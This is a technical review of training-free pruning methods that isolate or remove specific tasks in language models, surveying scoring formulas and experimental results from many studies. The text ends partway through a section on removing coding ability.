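# Removing task-specific capabilities from language models by pruning without retraining

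## Pruning, tasks and two ways to cut a model

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained neural network. Engineers mostly use it to make networks smaller and cheaper to run. In a language model that does many tasks, pruning can also change which tasks the model can do. A researcher estimates which parts matter for a task, such as writing code or translating, and uses those estimates to choose what to delete. In a training-free method, the researcher runs the model on some sample text, perhaps computes gradients once, deletes the chosen parts, and never adjusts the weights that remain.

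Pruning a model for a specific task can have either of two opposite aims. Pruning to isolate a task deletes the neurons it doesn't need, leaving a smaller model that can still do the task. Pruning to remove a task deletes neurons that it needs and other tasks don't, so the model loses that task and keeps the rest. The two are easy to confuse because both start by scoring neurons for importance, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

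People want the two cuts for different reasons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that a coding assistant built on a general model carries a great deal of knowledge that programmers will never use. A narrower model would be cheaper to run and might also be safer, since it could have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to inspect. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) instead want to remove high-risk skills from a model as a precaution against misuse and against models whose goals differ from their users'.

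### Neurons and weight matrices

A multi-task language model uses the same weights, the numbers set by training, for many kinds of text problem. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2022) prunes T5, a model that treats every problem as text generation. T5's input includes a short description of the task, such as judging the mood of a film review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the model writes out its answer. Chatbots are multi-task models too, with the user's request in place of the task description.

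Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sigma(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents a token at that point in the network. The matrix $W_1$ turns it into a longer list, typically four times as long. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each number in that list (a common choice sets negative numbers to zero), and $W_2$ returns the list to its original length, while $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. A feed-forward neuron is one position in the longer list, and its activation is the number there for a given token.

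Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write the same block as a sum over neurons, which makes the effect of pruning easier to see:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i + b_2$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is row $i$ of $W_2$, a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading each neuron as a memory whose input weights detect a pattern in the text and whose output vector favours the tokens likely to come next. Deleting neuron $i$ removes one term from the sum, whether or not that reading holds for every neuron.

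Deleting neuron $i$ removes column $i$ of $W_1$, entry $i$ of $b_1$ and row $i$ of $W_2$. The output keeps the same length, so the next layer doesn't need to change. Many recent models use a gated version of the block, which multiplies the input by two matrices separately and then multiplies the results element by element. In these models, deleting a neuron removes a slice from three matrices instead of two.

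Attention blocks also have neurons, though the term is less settled there. The block computes a value vector for each token, mixes the vectors of different tokens according to their relevance to the current token, and passes the result through an output matrix. Pochinkov and Schoots count each entry of the mixed vector as a neuron. To delete one, they remove the matching row of the value matrix, its bias entry and the matching column of the output matrix.

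All of this is structured pruning, which deletes whole units such as neurons or attention heads (the parallel sub-units of an attention block). Weight-level (or unstructured) pruning sets single entries of the matrices to zero and leaves the matrices the same shape. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, physically removed 35 percent of the feed-forward neurons from a model with seven billion weights. Its memory use fell from 14.3 to 10.6 gigabytes, and it produced text about a fifth faster. Scattered zeros bring no such gain without special software or hardware. But someone who wants to remove a skill may not care about speed, and weight-level cuts can be very fine. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, zeroed between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of a model's weights, which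 would be about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model of eight billion.

### Scores, samples and masks

To choose what to delete, a researcher gives each neuron or weight an importance score, which *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) defines as a number showing how much the network will degrade without that element. The obvious way to get one is to delete a neuron, measure the damage, put the neuron back and go on to the next. With around a million neurons in a mid-sized model, that is slow. The usual shortcut multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient:

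$$I_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the activation and $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The gradient is the rate at which $P$ changes as the activation changes. Deleting the neuron moves its activation from $h_i$ to zero, so the product is a straight-line estimate of how far $P$ would drop. One run forwards through the network and one backwards yields the estimate for every neuron at once. Yang and colleagues score the neurons of T5 in this way.

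This score is only an estimate. Michaud and colleagues compared a score of this type with the damage from actual deletions in a small model from Meta's open Llama family, and found a moderate correlation. Pochinkov and Schoots mostly use a score that takes less compute. It needs no gradient, only the average size of a neuron's activation. But this measures how active a neuron is, and an active neuron may have little influence on the answer.

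Some methods keep the sign of the gradient score and others discard it. The sign is useful for removing a behaviour because some weights suppress that behaviour, and deleting them would strengthen it. Orgad and colleagues therefore consider only weights whose deletion should make the target behaviour less likely. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a directional score for the same purpose.

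Calibration data is the text on which a researcher computes the scores. It can be very small. Yang and colleagues found ten labelled examples enough for a sentiment task. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, prune with 32 examples per dataset, and Siam and colleagues use 800 prompts. But a score measures a neuron's importance for that sample, which may not represent the task well. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) cites earlier findings that generic text, the default in much pruning work, can produce very inaccurate importance scores. Researchers therefore test pruned models on unseen domains, which are datasets, subjects or languages absent from the calibration data.

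A mask records which neurons or weights are kept and which are deleted. Yang and colleagues store one list of surviving neurons per task and apply the list each request needs, while keeping the full model intact on disk. This is convenient for isolating a skill but would not remove one, since anyone who can open the full model still has the skill. Removal requires the deletion to be permanent in any copy people receive.

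### To isolate or to remove

Removing a skill by pruning requires two samples. The forget set represents the skill to remove, and the retain set represents everything that should stay. Some papers, including the one by Orgad and colleagues, call these the pruning set and the preservation set. Pochinkov and Schoots divide each neuron's importance on the forget set by the sum of its importance on the retain set and a small constant, which avoids division by zero, and delete the neurons with the highest ratios. Orgad and colleagues instead list the top weights for each set and delete those that appear only on the forget set's list.

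This is a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model, usually by further training, so that it no longer shows some knowledge or skill. In much of the literature, the word means erasing the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's records. Pochinkov and Schoots use it to mean the loss of an ability, the sense relevant to pruning.

An invented example with six neurons and two tasks shows how the cuts differ.

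| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance for task A | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Importance for task B | 0 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 22 |
| A/(B+1) | 9 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 | |

Isolating task A means keeping the three neurons that matter most for it (neurons 1, 2 and 3) and deleting the others. Task A keeps 22 of its 24 points, so the cut succeeds as compression. But it fails to remove task B, which keeps 9 of its 22 points, nearly all of them in neuron 3.

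Removing A means ranking the neurons by A/(B+1) and deleting the top two, neurons 1 and 2. Task A loses 16 of its 24 points, while B loses only 1 of its 22. A still has 8 points, and deleting neuron 6 as well would take only one more from A and none from B. Neuron 3 is next in the ranking. Deleting it would remove almost all of A's remaining points, but B would lose 8 more. Neither cut fully separates the tasks because both rely on neuron 3.

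With only two tasks, isolating one is nearly the same as removing the other. Keeping the best three neurons for B means deleting 1, 2 and 6, which is almost the same as the cut that removes A. The two aims differ more in real models, which do many things, because a researcher who removes coding has to protect all the other abilities, which a researcher who isolates coding can ignore.

The measurements also differ. An isolation experiment can succeed without anyone checking what happened to the other skills, but the safety argument for narrow models depends on those skills staying lost. Michaud and colleagues cut a Llama model down for predicting Python code and say they did not test it on anything else. They did check in some small networks trained on artificial puzzles, which they pruned as hard as they could while keeping one puzzle recoverable. A little extra training often brought back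 some performance on a puzzle they had meant to remove.

A successful removal also does not identify the parts that would be enough to do the task. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers depended on a very small set of weights. Zeroing those weights sharply reduced such answers, but keeping only them and zeroing the rest made the model collapse.

Siam and colleagues made both cuts on the same models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics or code. Deleting the feed-forward neurons most selective for a model's speciality, about 10 percent of the total, destroyed its performance in that speciality. Deleting the least selective 35 percent left the larger mathematics model with 58 percent accuracy, down from 94. Because these models were already specialists, the results provide little evidence about how well a general model's skills can be separated, but they do show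 that the effect of pruning depends heavily on which end of the ranking is cut.

### Neurons that interact, and neurons with several functions

Adding up points, as in the example, is a simplification because neurons interact. Suppose neurons 4 and 6 could substitute for each other in task A. Deleting either would lose one point, but deleting both might lose far more than two. A deletion can also do less damage than expected, because another part of the model sometimes compensates for the part removed. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore cut in small steps and recompute the scores after each, which worked slightly better than a single large cut.

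Salim and colleagues ranked the units of Llama models by importance before pruning, then ranked the remaining units again afterwards. The two rankings correlated at 0.95 or above after a 10 percent cut, but only at 0.69 to 0.77 after a 50 percent cut. Scores from the whole model are therefore a decent guide to a light cut but a weaker one to a heavy cut.

The other difficulty is neuron 3. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context. Deleting it to weaken coding would also affect how the model handles dates.

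One explanation is superposition. On this view, a model stores features (properties of the text, such as being in French) as directions in its activation space. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so a model that stores more features than dimensions must let their directions overlap, and a single neuron then takes part in several features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that neurons can be polysemantic even when a model has enough dimensions for all its features, if the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons.

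A neuron that does one job can also be important for many tasks, if they all need that job done. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists the top 0.5 percent of neurons for each of seven tasks, including legal questions, mathematics, medicine and translation. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons on each list were on all seven lists, when chance alone should produce practically none. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, none of the 1,305 neurons on each list were on all seven, although some pairs of lists still overlapped substantially.

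Removing these shared neurons harms several tasks at once. For most of the tasks, zeroing the neurons listed for that task in the Llama model lowered performance on nearly all seven. When Onami and colleagues took the shared neurons off the lists, zeroing the rest hurt mainly the task that the list came from. An importance score doesn't show whether a neuron has several functions or one widely needed function, but this hardly matters for pruning, since deleting either kind harms more than one task.

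### The kinds of experiment

Researchers have studied these cuts with seven kinds of experiment. Two of them involve fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data.

| Experiment | What the researcher does | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Deletes what one task does not need, then tests that task | How much of the model can go before this task suffers? |
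| Removal | Deletes what one task needs, then tests that task and others | Can the model lose this skill and keep the rest? |
| Separability | Cuts deeper in steps, for different skills and models | How far can one skill fall before others fall with it? |
| Calibration swap | Changes the sample text and nothing else | How much does the result depend on the choice of sample? |
| Transfer | Tests the pruned model on unseen domains | Did the cut affect the skill in general, or only the kind of text in the sample? |
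| Comparison | Sets pruning beside fine-tuning and other unlearning methods | Does pruning remove more, or damage less, than the alternatives? |
| Recovery | Fine-tunes the pruned model briefly (a relearning test), or tries prompts meant to bring the skill back | Is the skill gone, or only blocked? |

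## Experiments that keep one task and delete the neurons it does not need

Yang and colleagues introduced the training-free version of this pruning in May 2023 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Earlier ways of shrinking a language model for one task needed further training, which takes a lot of computing and can overwrite what the model has already learned. As far as Yang and colleagues knew, nobody had compressed a multi-task language model without training it on the target task. Later researchers changed almost every part of the method but kept its basic plan of ranking a model's parts on samples of a task and deleting the lowest-ranked ones.

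### Attribution pruning in T5

The score is the product of activation and gradient described earlier, extended to answers of several word pieces. T5 writes an answer one piece at a time, so Yang and colleagues add up the gradients for every piece of the correct answer and then add up the results for every sample:

$$A_i = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} h_i \sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \frac{\partial P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})}{\partial h_i}$$

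Here $D$ is the task's dataset, $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct answer and $y_j$ is its $j$-th piece. A neuron scores high if its activity tends to make the correct answer more probable. The sum keeps the signs, so a neuron that helps on half the samples and hurts on the other half can score near zero.

Yang and colleagues rank the neurons in each layer separately and delete the same share from every layer. The remaining neurons form the task's mask, which the program applies when it receives a request for that task.

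The published formula for selecting the neurons contains a slip that matters to anyone who wants to repeat the work. The set of neurons to keep is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, i : \mathrm{rank}(i) < \lfloor k \times p \rfloor \,\}$$

where $k$ is the number of neurons in the layer and the most important neuron has rank 0. In a layer of 100 neurons with $p = 0.2$, this keeps the top 20. But the text calls $p$ the pruning rate, and the appendix describes keeping a share of $1-p$, which would be 80 neurons. The results fit the text, because Yang and colleagues treat a rate of 1.0 as the deletion of everything in a layer. The formula should therefore have $1-p$ where it has $p$.

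They tested the method on T5-base, which has 12 encoder layers that read the input and 12 decoder layers that write the answer. The model had already learned six tasks together:

| Dataset | Task |
|---|---|
| SST-2 | Judge whether a film review is positive or negative |
| MRPC | Decide whether two sentences mean the same |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage |
| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question |
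| CB and RTE | Decide whether one text follows from another |

For each task, they pruned at rates from 0.1 to 1.0 and measured accuracy on that task. They compared attribution with four other methods that need no training. One deleted neurons at random, and another deleted those with the smallest activations. A third replaced each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, a product of smaller matrices. The last computed attribution for randomly chosen words instead of the correct answer.

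### What the T5 experiments found

The main results are plotted as curves, which show the ranking of the methods more clearly than the exact figures. Attribution kept more accuracy than the alternatives in most cases. Activation size did almost no better than random deletion, and the low-rank approximation was usually about as poor. Chance also affects some of the curves. On RTE, the accuracy of randomly pruned models had a standard deviation of four to six percentage points between trials, so small gaps on that task mean little.

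Attribution for random words is the most informative comparison because it sometimes performed nearly as well as attribution for the right answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that even wrong words supply some useful gradient information. If so, part of the method's advantage comes from finding neurons that affect the output at all, rather than neurons that matter for the correct answer, and the name "task-specific" may be slightly too strong.

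The decoder tolerated pruning better than the encoder. Yang and colleagues conclude that the decoder handles more of the task-specific processing. Another explanation is that all six tasks require a short label as output, and generating one word may use very little of the decoder. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. Pruning the encoder and decoder together did no more damage than pruning them separately.

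In the encoder, accuracy depended more on self-attention (attention within the input) than on the feed-forward blocks. In the decoder, it depended most on cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the encoder's output. Low layers mattered more than high ones. Accuracy could survive even a rate of 1.0 in the chosen layers, partly because each block adds its output to its input, so information can pass around an empty block. The differences between parts of the model are evidence against using a uniform rate, but Yang and colleagues left layer-specific rates to future work.

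### Separate masks for kinds of task

T5-base is a small model, and picking a label is an easy task to preserve. In *SEAP*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Liang, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to Meta's LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They ran twelve datasets through the smaller model and found that its internal states were mixed together in the early layers but clustered by type of task in the deeper ones. They attribute this to each type of task activating its own set of neurons, which they call an expert activation path.

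The method sorts tasks into five types, each with its own calibration data and mask: code, mathematics, common sense, reading comprehension and factual knowledge. A small classifier uses the first internal state of an incoming prompt to select one of the five masks, so the user doesn't need to name the task.

The scores use no gradient. Liang and colleagues tried two, which they took from existing general-purpose pruning methods called FLAP and Wanda:

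$$s_i = \sigma_i^2\,\lVert w_i\rVert_2^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_i = \lVert h_i\rVert_2^2\,\lVert w_i\rVert_1$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the neuron's activation across prompts, $\lVert h_i\rVert_2$ is its average strength, and $w_i$ contains the neuron's outgoing weights. Activation size alone had failed in T5. These scores also include the size of the weights, so they estimate how much the neuron adds to the next step. Liang and colleagues did not compare these scores with attribution, so it's unclear how much the weight term helps.

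They also set a separate pruning rate for each layer instead of a uniform one. They pruned each layer at ten different rates, measured how far the model's final output moved from the original, and then pruned less from the layers that affected the output most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, these were the early layers, which matches the finding in T5.

The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests. FLAP and Wanda-sp (a structured version of Wanda) use the same mask for every task.

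| Share pruned | SEAP | FLAP | Wanda-sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| 20% | 58.5 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| 30% | 55.6 | 47.2 | 44.8 |
| 50% | 47.0 | 35.3 | 32.9 |

Random guessing on these nine tests would score about 33. At 50 percent pruning, Wanda-sp therefore did no better than guessing, while SEAP kept about half of the unpruned model's margin over guessing.

Part of SEAP's lead comes from how much it prunes from each layer. When Liang and colleagues gave FLAP the same layer rates, it rose to 54.5 at 20 percent pruning and 38.9 at 50 percent. FLAP uses the first of the two scores above, so the remaining gap (4 points at 20 percent and 8 at 50 percent) is mostly the effect of task-specific data and separate masks. This is the paper's cleanest evidence that different tasks depend on different neurons.

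Pruning harmed the model's ability to write out answers more than its ability to choose between them. The 20 percent cut lowered the multiple-choice average by less than a point, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 14.1 to 8.9 percent, and the share of short programming problems solved fell from 23.2 to 16.6 percent. Pruning with FLAP did far more damage, leaving both scores below 2 percent. Tests like the T5 study's six tasks, which only require picking a label, would probably not have revealed this kind of damage.

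### Language, domain and task as separate requirements

People often want a model for something more specific than "code" or "mathematics", such as summarising legal documents in Korean. In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe such a request by its language, domain and task, and collect a separate body of text for each of the three. The Korean texts cover many domains and tasks, the legal texts come in many languages, and the summarisation texts vary in both language and domain.

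Their method, Cus-Prun, measures how much a layer's output changes when a neuron is missing. For a feed-forward neuron, this is its activation multiplied by the length of its output vector, so the score resembles the ones in SEAP. A neuron counts as irrelevant to Korean if it falls in the lowest-scoring group for every Korean text. The method then deletes only the neurons that are irrelevant to all three requirements:

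$$\text{deleted} = \tilde N_{\text{language}} \cap \tilde N_{\text{domain}} \cap \tilde N_{\text{task}}$$

This is a cautious rule. A neuron that legal texts need will survive even if Korean and summarisation don't need it.

In a first trial, Zhao and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's parameters, using 50 machine-written documents per requirement. The pruned models kept 92 percent of the original score on Korean legal summaries, 83 percent on English medical questions and 94 percent on sentiment in Chinese shopping reviews.

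Zhao and colleagues then ran larger tests on four models, cutting a quarter of each. On Llama-3-8B, Cus-Prun reduced the average score across several domains from 59.8 to 53.2, while the best competing method reached 34.5. Cus-Prun lost one comparison on that model, scoring 52.2 on a set of summarisation and review tasks against 54.7 for LLM-Pruner. Its large leads elsewhere should be read with some care, because LLM-Pruner normally includes retraining after the cut, and they tested it without that step.

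Here too, accuracy fell more on tasks that require generated answers. On English school mathematics problems, which require written working, it fell from 58.3 to 37.0 percent, while on multiple-choice science questions it fell from 70.7 to 62.4 percent.

### Scores that combine general and task data

A model that answers medical questions also has to read English and follow instructions. Calibrating only on medical questions might undervalue the weights needed for these general skills, and using only web text might undervalue medical knowledge. In *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) calibrate on both kinds of text.

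They prune single weights and build on Wanda's score, which multiplies the square of a weight by the average square of the activation it receives. To justify this, they consider how the model's loss (its average error) changes when a weight is set to zero. The gradient of the loss should be close to zero in a well-trained model, so they drop the gradient term and estimate the remaining one, which depends on the curvature of the loss. Yang and colleagues instead used the gradient of the right answer's probability on a single task, which need not be close to zero in a model trained on six tasks.

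To combine the two sources, Tian and colleagues compare how strongly each input channel of a layer responds to general text and to task text. If the difference exceeds a threshold, they score the channel's weights using only the text that drew the stronger response. Otherwise they treat the channel as shared and give each of its weights the sum of both scores. Shared weights therefore tend to score about twice as high and are pruned last.

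The combined score was only slightly better than plain Wanda. Tian and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on general knowledge, medical and science questions. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy from 72.5 percent to 67.3 with Wanda and 68.4 with the combined score. With patterns of zeros that suit current hardware, the advantage shrank to 0.3 or 0.4 points. With 75 percent of the weights removed, accuracy was 34.0 percent with Wanda and 35.4 with the combined score. With 90 percent removed, both methods scored about 25 percent, the same as guessing.

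SEAP gained several times more from task data than Tian and colleagues did. It had more room to improve, since deleting whole neurons and heads with a general mask does much more harm than zeroing single weights. SEAP also makes a separate mask for each type of task, whereas Tian and colleagues pool all three question sets.

### Choosing experts from a few demonstrations

Many of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design, which suits this kind of pruning. Each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of a single large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Every expert takes up memory even though most are idle at any moment. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, has 256 experts per layer and needs about 750 gigabytes of memory in a compact number format.

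In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) first checked whether a model's experts specialise. They ranked the experts in each layer by the total weight the router gave them on mathematics, coding and science problems. The top 16 hardly overlapped between the three fields. The top 128 overlapped more, though many still ranked that high in only one field. Five coding problems were enough to identify over 90 percent of the top 128 experts, and 25 were enough to identify 99 percent.

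Their method, EASY-EP, takes 25 problems from a domain, lets the full model answer them, and runs the problems and answers through the model once. The score for expert $i$ is

$$I_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}\,\lVert e_{i,t}\rVert\,\bigl(1 - \cos(h_t, \tilde h_t)\bigr)$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens, $g_{i,t}$ is the weight the router gives the expert and $e_{i,t}$ is the expert's output. The product of $g_{i,t}$ and the length of $e_{i,t}$ is the most that the expert can add to the layer's result. The last factor compares the token's representation before and after the experts have acted ($h_t$ and $\tilde h_t$). If they barely change it, the cosine is close to 1 and the token counts for little. The method keeps the highest-scoring experts in each layer and deletes the others.

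Dong and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on eight benchmarks, pruning it for the domain of each. The average was 67.2 for the full model.

| How they chose the experts to keep | 128 of 256 kept | 64 of 256 kept |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 17.4 | 3.3 |
| How often the router uses them | 31.6 | 2.6 |
| Total router weight | 56.5 | 8.8 |
| EASY-EP | 66.6 | 45.2 |

Removing half the experts therefore barely reduced performance in the chosen domain. The smaller model fits on one server instead of two, and it produced about three times as much text on the same hardware. With only a quarter of the experts left, the score on a mathematics competition fell from 77.1 to 72.8, while the score on medical licensing questions fell from 92.7 to 26.6.

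In a separate test at that depth, with 64 experts, using router weight alone gave a score of 2.7 on the mathematics competition. Adding the length of the expert's output raised this to 65.3, adding the token factor instead raised it to 70.0, and adding both raised it to 72.8.

How much of a model can be removed varies by task. *How Many Parameters Does Your Task Really Need?* (2025) found that between 25 and 75 percent of a model's parameters could be removed with a loss of 1 to 5 percent in accuracy. In *TELL-TALE* (2025), deleting whole layers that were poorly suited to a task raised accuracy on it in several models of up to 8 billion parameters, though the method needs 500 to 1,500 examples of the task to choose the layers.

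### Useful neurons and selective neurons

All these methods keep the parts that contribute most to the task. An alternative is to keep the parts most specific to it, scored by dividing their importance for the task by their importance for everything else. This ratio works poorly for isolating a skill, although it is a natural choice for removing one, as in the work of Pochinkov and Schoots.

In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) pruned experts from two recent mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, to produce a model that writes code and fits on a developer's own machine. Jha expected that selecting experts by the ratio of their coding importance to their general importance would work well. The ratio did identify the experts specific to coding, but the code got worse as the selection relied more on this ratio and less on the size of each expert's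 contribution. Writing code also requires experts that every kind of text requires, and these have only a moderate ratio because they are important for both.

Siam and colleagues used a similarly selective score to prune specialised Qwen2.5 models. For each neuron, they subtracted its average activation on ordinary question answering and dialogue from its average activation on the target task, then divided by its standard deviation. They note that two neurons can have the same score even though one is much more active on the target task. For example, a neuron with an activation of 0.5 on the target task and 0.8 elsewhere can score the same as one with 0.1 and 0.4. This may be one reason their models declined early. The smaller coding model dropped from 63 to 48 percent after losing only 5 percent of its neurons. After a 30 percent cut, the larger mathematics model still got 69 percent of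 problems right, but in nearly every response it failed to stop and kept repeating itself.

No single score is best for every model. With half the experts removed, a score close to EASY-EP's worked best on Qwen. The pruned model solved 89.6 percent of problems on one coding test, up from 89.0 before the cut, and 72.8 percent on a second test, down from 77.2. On Gemma, total router weight beat that score by almost 13 points, the reverse of what Dong and colleagues found on DeepSeek-R1. Jha concludes that anyone using such a cut has to check it on their own model and task.

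### What happens to the other tasks

Methods that apply a mask on request leave the full model intact, so pruning for one task does not remove the model's ability to do others. For example, if someone sends SEAP a mathematics problem after a coding problem, it switches to the mathematics mask.

When researchers permanently delete parts of a model, performance on other tasks usually falls, but often not by much more than performance on the task they meant to keep. The table compares the kept skill with other abilities. Higher scores are better except for perplexity, which falls as the model gives more probability to the actual next words.

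| Cut | Kept skill, before and after | Other abilities, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: Llama-3-8B for one language, 25% deleted | 46.7 → 38.9 | 64.1 → 51.4 (English science, mathematics and knowledge) |
| Zhao and colleagues: Llama-3-8B for one exam, domain or task, 45% deleted | 59.7 → 50.6 | 63.1 → 48.4 (English knowledge) |
| Zhao and colleagues: Mistral-12B for Chinese medicine | 50.6 → 48.7 | 59.3 → 52.4 (general ability) |
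| Jha: Qwen3.6 for code, half the experts deleted | 89.0 → 89.6 | Perplexity on general chat 5.2 → 12.0 |

Cus-Prun's cautious rule helps to explain why general ability survives so well in the first three rows, and Zhao and colleagues count this as a success. Jha's model is closer to a real specialist. Its perplexity on general chat more than doubled, although 30 percent of the calibration data was general text. But perplexity is weak evidence about skills. In the same study, a model that kept a quarter of its experts had better perplexity on code than one that kept three eighths, yet solved 7 percentage points fewer coding problems. The higher perplexity on general chat therefore shows broad damage, but not which abilities, if any, the model lost.

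Siam and colleagues also tested the tasks they were willing to lose. Deleting the neurons least selective for mathematics or code changed the models' answers in question answering and dialogue more than random deletion did. But they measured how similar the new answers were to the original model's, not whether the new answers were wrong.

Another problem is that much of what these cuts delete may not belong to any particular task. Dong and colleagues averaged the expert scores from six domains and kept the same 128 experts for all of them. DeepSeek-R1 still averaged 61.5, compared with 67.2 for the full model and 66.6 for the versions pruned for each domain separately. Half the experts were therefore nearly dispensable for all six domains, and deleting them to keep mathematics does little to remove coding. Dong and colleagues also found that a model pruned for mathematics alone could still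 solve many coding problems. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports a similar result for neurons. In six models, keeping the same 75 percent of the neurons inside the experts for all domains preserved between 90 and 98 percent of performance.

These cuts all stop while the model is still useful for several things. Michaud and colleagues ran a stricter test on their puzzle networks, pruning as much as they could while keeping the network able to solve the chosen puzzle. The chosen puzzle and the unwanted one each combined three simpler puzzles, which ask whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. A little further training often restored part of the network's ability to solve the unwanted puzzle.

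That training lasted 1,000 steps, too few to learn such a puzzle from scratch, so any recovery means some of the original mechanism had survived. Other networks, which differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, did not regain the ability to solve the unwanted puzzle, and the pruning that isolated one puzzle had also removed the ability to solve the other.

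## Experiments that delete one skill and keep the rest

To remove a skill, a researcher deletes the neurons ranked most important. This can easily damage the whole model, so a low score on the unwanted skill doesn't by itself show that the other skills survived. Researchers need to compare the drop in that skill with the drop in the others.

### How selective pruning scores and cuts

Pochinkov and Schoots call their method selective pruning. It starts from an observation about activations: for most tokens, most neurons have an activation at or near zero. They treat zero as the default and score a neuron by how far it departs from zero on a dataset $D$. They tried four measures:

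$$I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\#\{d \in D : z(d) > 0\}}{|D|} \qquad I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z(d)|$$

$$I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} z(d)^2} \qquad I_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \bigl(z(d) - \bar z\bigr)^2}$$

Here $z(d)$ is the neuron's activation on token $d$, and $\bar z$ is its average over the dataset. The first measure counts how often the neuron is active, and the second averages the size of its activation. The root mean square gives extra weight to large activations. The standard deviation measures how much the activation varies, on the reasoning that a neuron whose activation never changes carries no information about the text.

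Two invented neurons show how the measures can disagree.

| | Activations on four tokens | Frequency | Mean absolute value | Root mean square | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1.73 |
| Neuron B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

B ranks first by frequency, the two tie by mean absolute value, and A ranks first by the other two measures. For feed-forward neurons, the choice of measure hardly mattered in some models but mattered considerably in others. The mean absolute value was the most reliable overall, so Pochinkov and Schoots used it for their main results.

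The pruning score is the ratio described earlier:

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

A ratio can give high scores to neurons that do very little. With $\epsilon$ close to zero, a neuron with importance 0.02 on the forget set and 0.001 on the retain set scores 20, while one with 2 and 0.5 scores only 4. Deleting the second neuron would probably weaken the unwanted skill much more. A larger $\epsilon$ reduces this effect.

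The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on both samples and record each neuron's average activation. The main experiments used 100,000 next-token predictions per sample.
2. Compute the scores and delete the top 2 percent of feed-forward neurons.
3. Test the model on both kinds of text.
4. Recompute the scores on the pruned model and cut again.

Pochinkov and Schoots repeated this 50 times, until no feed-forward neurons remained, to see how the damage progressed. Someone using the method would stop earlier, for example when accuracy on the retain set had fallen by a preset amount.

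Rescoring matters mostly for deep cuts. In the early stages, a single cut based on the original scores did slightly better than repeated small cuts with rescoring, though the difference was close to statistical error. In the late stages, accuracy on the forget set sometimes rose as the single cut grew. The samples used for scoring ranged from a thousand to a million predictions, and larger samples gave more targeted cuts but took proportionally longer.

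### Removing code from a general model

The main experiment aimed to remove a model's coding ability and keep its ability to handle general text. The forget set came from a collection of GitHub code in many programming languages, and the retain set came from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. About a tenth of the Pile is code, so Pochinkov and Schoots filtered out the text labelled as GitHub. Some code remained, which probably made the two skills look slightly less separable than they are.

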